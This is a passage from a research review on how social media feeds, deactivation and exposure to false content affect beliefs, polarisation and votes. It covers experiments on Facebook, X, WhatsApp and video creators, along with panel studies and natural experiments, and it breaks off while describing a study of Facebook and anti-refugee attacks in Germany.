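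A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected the result. In Guess's experiment, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 59.1% of the chronological feed's. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, then without them the ranked feed's share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78%, of the chronological feed's. Ranking would then have reduced the share of untrustworthy content by 22% instead of 41%.

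On these assumptions, the critique halves the finding but does not reverse it. The correction would be smaller if the measures covered only the weeks after the election. It would be larger if a surge of false claims about the election result hid part of the measures' effect, which Bagchi and colleagues consider possible. Bagchi's team also defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess's team, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable.

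The critique weakens the findings on belief less. During the experiment, the chronological group saw more untrustworthy content than the other group, whatever the reason, and the researchers detected no effect on its members' beliefs. But the measures make the experiment, and the rest of the project, a poor guide to Facebook in ordinary times.

González-Bailón and colleagues show how unusual the period was. They tracked posts that fact-checkers had rated false and users had reshared at least 100 times. Views of these posts fell from about 50 million a day in early July to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after the vote, fell again later in November and rose in December, when Meta was withdrawing the emergency measures. The researchers could not prove that the measures caused these changes, but they found it hard to think of another reason why views of false political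 posts would nearly stop just before a bitterly contested election.

Allcott's volunteers therefore left Facebook during weeks when it was showing unusually few widely shared false posts. If Facebook's effect on false beliefs depends on how much false content it carries, leaving at other times would probably have a larger effect than the small one found in that experiment.

In the same study, a label for "untrustworthy" sources caught about 16,000 of the roughly 114,000 widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The label covered only Pages, groups and websites, and ordinary users had first posted 89% of the false posts. An experiment that relied on such labels could misjudge what its volunteers saw.

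### The reply and the question of trust

*Science* published the critique in September 2024, along with a reply from Guess's team and an editorial by the journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the team replied that its results had always been a comparison with the ranking system in use at the time. The team agreed that readers should not apply the results to other periods, but pointed out that the original paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. It stood by its overall conclusions.

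Thorp asked Wagner whether Facebook should have been more open with the researchers. Wagner answered that the company had announced changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much, which "doesn't do Facebook any favors" when so many people suspect it of hiding things. Meta told Thorp that it had been open about the measures. That is hard to reconcile with what González-Bailón and colleagues report, which is that the academics among them asked Meta for more details about the measures and did not get them.

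Bagchi and colleagues argue that a company that knows it is being studied could change its system to look better. The academics had to file their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking system. The paper offers no evidence that Meta changed its system to look better, and the election is an obvious alternative reason for the changes. But outsiders cannot rule it out, because the public does not know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did.

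The critique also suggests that a platform can quickly reduce false content by changing its ranking. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company dropped the measures because it wanted to keep growing.

### What the null results rule out

In the three feed experiments, the confidence intervals for the effect on dislike of the other party's supporters extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side of zero, according to Cunningham. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that this dislike has grown in the United States by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The experiments therefore exclude an effect larger than about a year and a half of growth at that rate.

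The null result for beliefs about elections is consistent with an effect of 0.04 s.d. Suppose that three in ten users believe that officials rig elections. One standard deviation of that yes-or-no belief is about 46 percentage points, so 0.04 s.d. is about 1.8 points. Leaving Facebook for five weeks could then have lowered the share from 30% to 28.2%, a difference of 1.8 million people among 100 million users. The real measure averaged answers to six questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale. An effect of that size would not explain why so many Americans came to distrust the 2020 result, but it would not be trivial.

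Cunningham argues that small effects in these experiments are compatible with large effects on society. The feed changes cut each volunteer's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15%, had been in place for only about six weeks at the time of the average survey answer, and did not alter the feeds of friends and family. Roughly adjusting for these limits, Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 to 20 times as large as the experiments would measure. Multiplying the upper limit of 0.03 s.d. by 10 to 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 s.d., compared with a total rise of about 1.1 s.d. over 40 years. On these figures, social media could have caused up to about half of the rise. Cunningham also calls the results consistent with social media having caused all of the rise, but that would need a larger multiplier.

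Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation, for reasons unrelated to these experiments. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries have not seen a similar rise.

The same multiplier may not apply to false beliefs, because it assumes that small effects build up over the years. Unless people keep seeing the claim, a false belief might instead fade, as the effects of fact-checks did in the survey experiments.

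### Out of the experiments' reach

Most of the volunteers had used Facebook for years before the experiments began, so a few weeks of a different feed may not have undone the effects of the old one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), whose experiment on X appears in the next section, suspect that this is why Meta's results were null, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effects of their experiment depended on how long people had been on Facebook. This is only limited evidence against the explanation, because nearly everyone in the sample may have joined long enough ago for any lasting effect to have set in.

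The experiments also changed very few feeds. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, and the like-minded experiment involved about one in 10,000 of them. As in Twitter's experiment, volunteers with a chronological feed still saw what friends on ranked feeds had shared, which probably shrinks the measured effect. Removing reshares for everybody would also have given false posts fewer chances to spread from person to person. González-Bailón and colleagues found that such posts relied on this kind of spread more than others did, and that less than 1% of users produced most false posts. Removing reshares from one volunteer's feed doesn't stop those users from reaching everybody else. Such experiments also can't detect whether ranking changes what politicians and journalists choose to post.

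Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If false content moved 1% of volunteers by one standard deviation and left everybody else unchanged, the average would move by 0.01 s.d., well inside the intervals. Nyhan and colleagues did not plan a separate analysis of the heaviest consumers of false content. This matters because a small minority can do serious harm.

The volunteers for the deactivation experiment were more liberal and more interested in politics than other Facebook users. Facebook invited 10.6 million people, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups, but weighting can correct only for characteristics that they measured. Someone who relies on Facebook for most of their news might have refused to leave it for $150, and Facebook might affect that person's beliefs the most.

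Finally, all the volunteers lived in the United States during a presidential election, when television, friends and campaigns were also competing to persuade them. Facebook may have more influence where people have fewer other sources of news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people learn some news from Facebook. But France, like the United States, has many news outlets, so it is a poor guide to countries with few. Facebook itself was also different in those countries, because the company did far less to moderate content outside the United States.

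## Feed and deactivation experiments run without the platforms

Researchers outside the platform companies cannot alter a ranking system, but they can pay randomly chosen users to switch feeds, install browser software, change whom they follow or stop logging in.

### Working from outside

The simplest method is to pay people to change a setting. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so researchers could randomly assign participants to one of them. They could test only the two feeds that X offered, and they mostly had to trust participants to stay on their assigned feed.

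A browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to a web browser, gives researchers more control. When the volunteer opens X, the platform sends posts as usual. The extension passes them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a different order and can remove or add posts. But extensions don't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens.

Paying people to deactivate their accounts, the method of Meta's largest test, needs no software but gives the least specific result. Someone who leaves a platform loses false posts, true news and friends' photos at once, and fills the time with something else.

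*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explains that these methods appeal to researchers because real-world experiments on a platform's features generally need the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give. A newer option, which may suit researchers better, is to run experiments inside smaller working platforms such as Bluesky. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that these networks let outsiders write their own ranking systems and moderation tools. But people who choose such networks may differ from those who use X or Facebook.

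All these methods leave other people's feeds as they were, so they share that limit with Meta's experiments.

### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of a feed setting. Through the polling company YouGov, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 people completed.

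Before the study, 76% of the participants (3,759 people) had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% (1,206) had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments, measuring the effect of switching the ranked feed on for people who started on the chronological feed and of switching it off for people who started on the ranked one.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranked feed on | Effect of switching it off |
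|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Had a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | −7.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Index of all the political attitudes (higher means more conservative) | +0.12 s.d. | +0.02 s.d. |

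Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. An effect of 0.12 s.d. would make the average person who switched to the ranked feed more conservative than about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the columns. If switching the feed off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 s.d. It didn't fall at all, in a sample three times as large.

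Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported. The changes in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

They also offered participants extra money to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists, both liberal and conservative, made up 27.3% of the ranked feed and 21.5% of the chronological feed.

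The largest political change was a drop in news. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the ranked one, a fall of 58%. The drop affected liberal and conservative outlets alike. Hodler said in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that it was "shocking" to see the system promote activists' simplistic statements over high-quality journalism.

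### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that ranking changes whom people follow. Suppose a woman on the chronological feed switches to the ranked one in July. It shows her an unfamiliar activist's posts about crime, and she follows him. If she goes back to the chronological feed in September, his posts will still appear there.

The data fit this explanation. People who switched the ranked feed on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the ranked feed off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before.

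If this is right, the null result from Meta's chronological feed experiment does not show that ranking has no political effect. Audits that use a chronological baseline would also understate amplification, as the simulation of 100 artificial accounts suggested.

But the evidence for this step is thinner than for the change in opinions. Only 2,387 participants shared the names of their accounts, and 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. The study also did not have anyone turn the ranked feed on and then off again, so the researchers used data on people who had been on the ranked feed before the study began to infer that the effect lasts.

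The two groups might also have differed from the start, because participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. The results held when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to reject the default feed and to react differently to new content. The estimate of 0.12 s.d. therefore describes people who had chosen the chronological feed, and may not equal the effect that ranking once had on the other three quarters of participants.

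Compliance is a smaller worry. In the full sample, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension recorded 89% of its users on the assigned feed, though these volunteers may be unusually conscientious. The estimates are intention-to-treat effects, which include people who didn't keep to their assigned feed, so the true effect of the ranked feed is probably a little larger.

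The timing of the experiment matters more, because it took place after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump, on a platform whose owner can change the ranking at any time without telling anyone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that the system promotes whatever attracts the most engagement. That content happened to be conservative in the United States in 2023, but the same kind of ranking might promote the left in another country or year.

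### Opinions are not false beliefs

The experiment measured opinions. Its surveys had no quiz on true and false claims like the one in Meta's deactivation experiment, and the researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by accuracy. People can rank crime above health care as a priority, or dislike Zelensky, without believing anything false. The survey question closest to a factual one was whether the investigations into Trump were an attempt to stop his campaign, which is a disputed claim about prosecutors' motives.

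A shift to the right also does not in itself harm democracy, any more than a shift to the left would, because citizens in a democracy are supposed to be able to change each other's minds. In the theories set out earlier, the harm comes from false beliefs, which the experiment did not measure.

The X experiment does bear on the link between exposure and opinion. Turning on the ranked feed changed political opinions within a few weeks among people who had not been using it, whereas Meta's experiments had detected no such change. Replacing news organisations with activists could also have led to more false beliefs, since news organisations usually check claims before publishing and activists need not. That remains a guess, because some outlets are unreliable and some activists are careful.

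Another reasonable objection to X's influence is that if one company's software can shift the opinions of millions of people, its owner has a kind of political power that nobody elected them to hold. Correcting false posts would not answer this objection, because it would apply even if every post on the platform were true.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

The audits found more hostile posts in ranked feeds, so ranking could also make people dislike each other more. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with a browser extension. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

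A language model identified the political posts in each participant's "For You" feed, then checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, and biased treatment of politicised facts. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw on X before the intervention.

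The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three as a baseline. Of the 1,256 Americans who finished, 727 took part in a trial in which the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed for a random half, cutting their exposure to such posts by 91%. The other 529 took part in a trial in which it inserted polarising posts from other participants' feeds for a random half, raising their exposure by 23%.

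Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Each 95% interval only just excludes zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). However, the two trials used different people and shifted feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so together they are more convincing than either would be alone. The researchers estimate that each effect equals about three years of the long-run growth in dislike between the parties.

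The posts also affected people's mood. In short surveys within the feed, participants who saw fewer polarising posts were about five points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about five points angrier. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) said the extension had not affected their experience of X. Piccardi told Stanford University (2025) that participants "felt colder" when they were exposed to more of the posts.

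Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither switch changed affective polarisation. The results may differ because switching feeds changed the share of partisan posts by only a few percentage points, whereas the extension removed nine tenths of the most hostile ones from view. They may also differ because Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and did so during a presidential campaign.

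The language model rated posts for hostility, not truth. Of the eight features, biased treatment of politicised facts is the closest to misinformation. Participants who saw a higher proportion of posts with that feature felt colder towards the other party by the end, but the researchers did not randomly assign that proportion, so it may not be the cause.

In a much longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to apply one of five ranking systems to people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds during the six months around the 2024 election. Other researchers proposed systems, experts chose the best, and the team added two of its own. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds were left unchanged. One system moved up posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another replaced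 political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

Together, the five systems reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 s.d. One component, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, fell by 1.5 points, roughly as much as it grows in two and a half years. The systems also slightly raised trust in other people but did not change support for partisan violence.

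The estimate is less certain than the sample size would imply, because only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, so one of them could look significant by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because Piccardi's team found a similar result and the effects of all five systems were in the same direction.

The result most relevant to false beliefs came from *Add News*, a system that inserted posts from 95 credible news organisations, matched to each user's interests, until they made up as much as 15% of the feed. X's own ranking had the opposite effect on news in 2023. The added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 s.d. but had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news. Participants also reported worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues call the null result on knowledge surprising. It may be because participants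 still had unaltered feeds on their phones, or because they scrolled past news they hadn't asked for.

The systems also had different commercial effects, with people spending about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X. A platform can therefore make its feed less hostile without greatly reducing the time users spend on it, at least among people using a computer.

### Leaving Facebook in the United States and Bosnia

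Two years before Meta's project, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists ran a deactivation experiment without the company's involvement. They paid a random group of American Facebook users about $100 to stay off the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone, and reported being slightly happier. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

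In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook made people's views on policy issues less polarised and left them less informed about the news. Meta's 2020 experiment also found that people became less informed, but it did not find that their views became less polarised. Leaving Facebook in 2018 did not change whether people believed false news, according to VoxDev's *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation* (2024), while the 2020 experiment found a small, uncertain improvement in people's beliefs about false claims. Together, these studies suggest that a few weeks without Facebook has at most a small effect on Americans' false beliefs.

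Nejla Asimovic and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where memories of the 1990s war still divide Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. In July 2019, they paid a random group to stay off Facebook for the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when the researchers expected hostile and divisive posts to be common. The people who stayed off Facebook reported lower regard for the other ethnic groups than the people who stayed on it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

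The effect likely came from what people did instead of using Facebook. It appeared mainly among participants in places where nearly everyone belonged to one ethnic group. For them, Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met people from other groups, and without it they spent the week of the anniversary with people like themselves. The sample was small, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a platform's absence may not be neutral.

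People who left Facebook in Bosnia also knew less about current events, as in the American experiments and the French one.

### False rumours on WhatsApp

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, by Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, reports the most direct test of whether seeing false claims in daily life makes people believe them. The experiment, run in Brazil, studied WhatsApp, a messaging service with nearly two billion users and the main social platform in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. WhatsApp has no ranked feed, and messages spread when people forward them to friends and groups, so the experiment can test the effect of exposure on belief but not the effect of algorithmic amplification.

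For the three weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers paid a random group of WhatsApp users to turn off automatic downloads and not to open videos, images or audio messages, the formats that carry most of the app's political rumours. Asking people to give up WhatsApp altogether was not realistic, because Brazilians use it for work and family. More than 700 people took part, and the researchers monitored whether they complied.

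A few days after the vote, participants looked at eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought it was true. The group without media files recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false rumours. They also recalled fewer true stories, but the drop was much smaller.

They were no better at judging which headlines were true, and their dislike of the other candidate's supporters did not change. Their exposure to false claims had fallen substantially just before an election, with no measurable change in their beliefs.

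This weakens but does not refute the claim that false posts readily create false beliefs. With 700 people in two equal groups, an experiment would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.2 s.d. If reducing exposure by one s.d. lowered false belief by 0.3 s.d., a strong effect, the actual reduction of 0.38 s.d. would have lowered belief by about 0.11 s.d., which the experiment would probably have missed. Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, themselves describe the study as having low statistical power.

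The average also combined two opposite effects. According to VoxDev, people who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day got better at identifying false rumours when they stopped opening media files, while people who had rarely received any got worse. The first group's improvement is what one would expect if seeing many rumours misleads people. The second group may have lost some of the little news they were getting. Splitting a small sample makes chance findings more likely, so these results are more a reason for further tests than a conclusion. But they fit the exposure data, in which a minority of people see most of the false content.

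The same group then ran a larger experiment around elections in India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024, with 2,220 people in the final sample. For four weeks, some participants kept media files switched off, and others limited themselves to five minutes of WhatsApp a day. The comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days. Ventura and Tucker report that the restrictions again reduced exposure to false rumours, true news and uncivil messages. Participants felt happier and less anxious, and spent more time offline. Their accuracy in judging headlines and their political attitudes did not change.

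The larger study makes it harder to attribute the null result to Brazil or to a tiny sample. But like Meta's experiments, it may have been too short to undo the effects of years of use. Seeing a rumour less often on WhatsApp would also make little difference to what people believe if one exposure is enough to convince them or if they hear it from a neighbour.

### Changing whom people follow

If the accounts people follow explain why X's ranked feed had a lasting effect, changing which accounts they follow should change their opinions too. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How social media creators shape mass politics* with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.

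From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five video creators. One group received progressive creators who mostly discussed politics. A second received progressive creators who mostly posted about subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally about a policy issue. A third received creators who avoided politics, and a comparison group received no recommendations. To get people to watch, the researchers offered some of them $20 for each of nine quizzes on the creators' non-political content. Those participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

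Around the time of the election, participants who followed progressive creators had more liberal policy opinions than those who followed non-political ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Those who followed the mainly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Part of the gap came from people assigned to the non-political creators becoming more conservative, perhaps because the quizzes made them spend more time on platforms where right-leaning content was then doing well. But the effect did not depend wholly on that comparison, since participants with progressive creators also gave about 10 percentage points more to liberal causes, relative to conservative ones, than people who had no recommendations.

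These effects are about as large as the effect of X's ranked feed, but in the opposite direction. Anyone who sees the shift on X as damage to democracy would have to explain why this one is not, or accept that both are ordinary persuasion. As on X, the researchers measured opinions and votes but did not test for false beliefs. Political knowledge rose in all three groups that followed creators, including the one with non-political creators, so at least some of the gain probably came from spending more time on social media.

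The mostly apolitical creators moved opinions about as much as the political ones, with far fewer political videos. Participants rated the apolitical creators as more informative and more trustworthy. This suggests that a trusted cookery creator who occasionally gives bad advice about vaccines could be more persuasive than an account that posts only about vaccines. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its creators promoted false health claims.

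Following five new creators also did not noticeably change the political mix of the rest of a participant's feed. This is some evidence that on these platforms, at least over five months, following a few creators did not lead the ranking system to show people more and more similar content.

Persuading people to follow better sources without paying them is much harder. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) used fact-checks to identify five X accounts with large audiences that had repeatedly shared false health claims. In February 2025, they bought advertisements aimed at random samples of those accounts' American followers. Some advertisements asked people to follow the CDC, and others suggested Those Nerdy Girls, a group of women scientists who explain health research to the public. Half of the advertisements used plain wording, and half appealed to independence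 by urging readers to "break the bubble" of their usual information.

X showed the advertisements 28,582 times, and about 1% of those views led to a click. The appeal to independence on behalf of the CDC had the highest click rate, 1.56%, compared with 0.8% to 0.9% for the others. People who clicked still had to press a button to follow the account. The follower list that Those Nerdy Girls shared with the researchers showed that 118 clicks had produced three new followers, at a cost of more than $100 each.

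Many people ignore advertisements of any kind, so the result does not prove that these users were unusually closed to health authorities. It does suggest that outsiders have difficulty changing the mix of accounts people follow, which matters if ranking helped to select those accounts. The experiment cannot show whether following an advertised account would have changed anyone's beliefs about vaccines. X cut back the data available to researchers during the study, and the CDC declined to share its list of followers, so Kurek and colleagues never learned how many of the 178 people who clicked on the CDC's advertisements went on to follow it. At the rate for Those Nerdy Girls, four or five would have done so.

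## Panel studies and natural experiments

Randomised experiments can rarely explain real votes, crimes and deaths, so researchers turn to panel studies and natural experiments. A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, and researchers can link their answers to records of what they did online. A natural experiment can use official counts for a whole population and detect effects that take years to develop. Neither design needs a platform's cooperation.

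Panel studies and natural experiments both rely on comparisons that researchers did not randomize. Budak and colleagues think people are especially likely to mistake correlation for cause when judging social media, because its use grew over the same two decades in which several social trends worsened.

### Comparing people with themselves

If heavy Facebook users believe more false claims than other people, the reason may be their age, schooling or distrust of the news. A panel study can control for such differences by comparing each person with themselves over time. Suppose a woman's daily Facebook use rises from 30 minutes in September to 90 minutes in October. If she gets worse at spotting false claims, while people whose use stayed the same do not, her age and schooling cannot explain the decline, because they did not change.

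Comparing a person with herself over time can still mislead if something else changes along with her social media use. In the October before an election, she may spend more time on Facebook and also watch more television news, which could correct the false claims she reads and hide the harm. The method also cannot measure the effect of habits that never vary. A man who has watched two hours of YouTube a day for ten years adds nothing to the comparison, though he may be the person YouTube has affected most.

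*Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) used this method in three-wave panels during the 2012 and 2016 campaigns. In 2012, using social media for political information slightly increased false beliefs about President Obama, mostly among strong partisans, but did not increase false beliefs about the Republican candidate. In 2016, when the questions covered campaign issues, social media use had no overall effect on false beliefs. These surveys relied on people's own reports of their social media use, which are often wrong.

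Garrett's group then added tracking software in two American panels run by the polling company YouGov (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*). One panel had five waves, about two weeks apart, around the 2020 election, and the other had seven monthly waves on COVID-19 from December 2020. The software recorded the apps and websites that 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second used on their phones, tablets and computers.

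Before each wave, the researchers looked for news stories that had recently drawn many reactions on social media, and turned the central claims into short statements, some true and some false. Participants rated each from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, where guessing would produce 0.5. Someone who calls every statement true, or every statement false, scores no better than chance, so the score separates knowledge from gullibility and blanket suspicion.

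The average score was about 0.75 in both panels. Software-recorded time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram had no significant relationship with the score, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. Only self-reported use had a significant relationship with the score. People who reported more YouTube use in either panel, or more Twitter use in the COVID-19 panel, were slightly better at telling true claims from false, scoring about 0.01 higher per unit of reported use. Li and colleagues suspect that these small differences come from errors in self-reports.

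This is good evidence against the simplest fear, that more time on the big platforms generally leaves people worse informed. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of false content, because an extra hour on Facebook mostly adds posts unrelated to false claims. It also reveals little about the people most at risk. If 1% of users see most of the false posts, as the exposure studies suggest, the two tracked samples contained about six and ten such people. Participants also had to agree to be tracked, and people who distrust institutions may be more likely to refuse. The election panel also overlapped with Facebook's emergency measures, when the platform carried unusually little false content.

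### Russian posts and the 2016 vote

A panel can test the effect of particular content if researchers know who received it. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users to the tweets in their timelines between April and November 2016, then looked for tweets from the Internet Research Agency's fake American accounts.

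In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four such tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. A small minority of respondents received nearly all of them, and the typical respondent received none. Most were retweets by accounts the respondent followed. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the tweets mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

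Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall, in April and again shortly before the election. They also ranked the candidates, and YouGov later asked how they had voted. Eady and colleagues compared changes in these answers between people who received more and fewer Russian tweets. They found no meaningful relationship with issue positions, with how far apart people thought the candidates were, or with votes. In 17 of 18 tests on issues and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 s.d. That limit is loose, since X's ranked feed shifted attitudes by only 0.12 s.d. in the 2023 experiment.

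The estimate for votes is more precise. Compared with no exposure, people's actual exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. This estimate applies to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. Even if support rose by the full 0.78 points, and all of it came from people switching from Clinton to Trump, which doubles the effect on the margin, the margin in the whole electorate would move by about 0.3 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points.

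Eady and colleagues stress that they cannot call these relationships causal. Twitter could have shown people tweets that they never read, and the analysis covered only text on Twitter, not Facebook or the Democratic Party emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. They also say such a campaign might succeed by provoking a reaction at home, if citizens come to think that foreigners are deciding their elections. A study of the people who saw the tweets would miss that effect.

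### Twitter's early spread and the vote for Trump

Natural experiments need an accident that changed how much people used social media but did not otherwise affect the outcome. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2023) use Twitter's advertising at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007. The company, then a year old and barely known, put screens in the hallways and let visitors sign up by text message. Twitter use grew quickly in the places the new users came from, and because a social network is more useful when your neighbours are on it, those places still had higher Twitter use years later.

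The researchers counted the festival account's followers in each American county who had joined Twitter that month. They also controlled for followers who had joined before the festival, because festival-goers come from unusual places. The number of these earlier followers indicates local interest in the festival, but it did not predict later Twitter use.

The calculation has two steps. First, a county with 10% more festival joiners had about 5.2% more Twitter users in 2014–15. Second, more festival joiners went with a lower vote share for Trump. Dividing the second relationship by the first gives the effect of Twitter:

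effect of Twitter users on Trump's share = −0.011 ÷ 0.523 = −0.021

The calculation uses the logarithm of the number of users, so 10% more Twitter users lowered Trump's share of the vote by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. An increase of 30% would have lowered it by about 0.6 points, enough to reverse the 2016 result in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, because each switched vote changes the margin by two votes.

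The finding that Twitter lowered Trump's vote share surprised many people, because a popular account credits social media with his victory. Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the effect to the content on Twitter at the time. Tweets about Trump were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican, and survey data suggest that the voters who switched were independents and moderates. The researchers found no effect on the same counties' votes in earlier presidential elections or in races for Congress.

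The main objection is that counties that sent people to a technology festival may have turned against Trump for other reasons. Educated, young and urban places disliked him more than they had disliked earlier Republicans, and that would also have appeared in the presidential race but not in congressional races. As the researchers added controls for population, schooling, jobs and past votes, the relationship between festival joiners and Trump's share shrank by about four fifths, from −0.053 to −0.011. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter about seven times as much as the measured ones to explain the remaining relationship. This is reassuring, but it depends on assumptions about how the measured and unmeasured differences are related.

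Another natural experiment had the opposite result. According to Fujiwara and colleagues, Rotesi (2019, unpublished) used transfers of basketball players who had Twitter accounts, reasoning that a player's arrival draws local fans to the platform. Rotesi found that Twitter lowered the Democratic share of the vote in the elections from 2008 to 2016. Fujiwara and colleagues note that pooling those years makes it unclear whether the effect existed before Twitter was popular. Still, both designs are reasonable, so their conflicting results should lower confidence in each.

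Fujiwara and colleagues also say that their design cannot separate misinformation from anything else on Twitter. A moderate who turned against Trump after reading Trump's tweets, for example, was not misled by a false post. The study is evidence that a platform can change votes, but it does not test whether false beliefs caused the change. The effect also depends on the content the platform shows. When researchers switched users to X's ranked feed in 2023, under a new owner, the users' opinions moved to the right.

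### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

In 2015 and 2016 about a million refugees arrived in Germany, and attacks on them became common. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz 2019) uses a record of 3,335 incidents that two charities compiled between January 2015 and early 2017. About two thirds were damage to refugees' housing, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson.

The researchers measured anti-refugee feeling on Facebook by counting, each week, the posts containing the word "Flüchtling" (refugee) on the page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that let anyone post there. They measured each town's exposure by the number of its residents who had been active on that page. They had no list of such people, so they looked up users' home towns by hand and found 39,632. Their model was, in outline,

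attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD-page users per resident × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect
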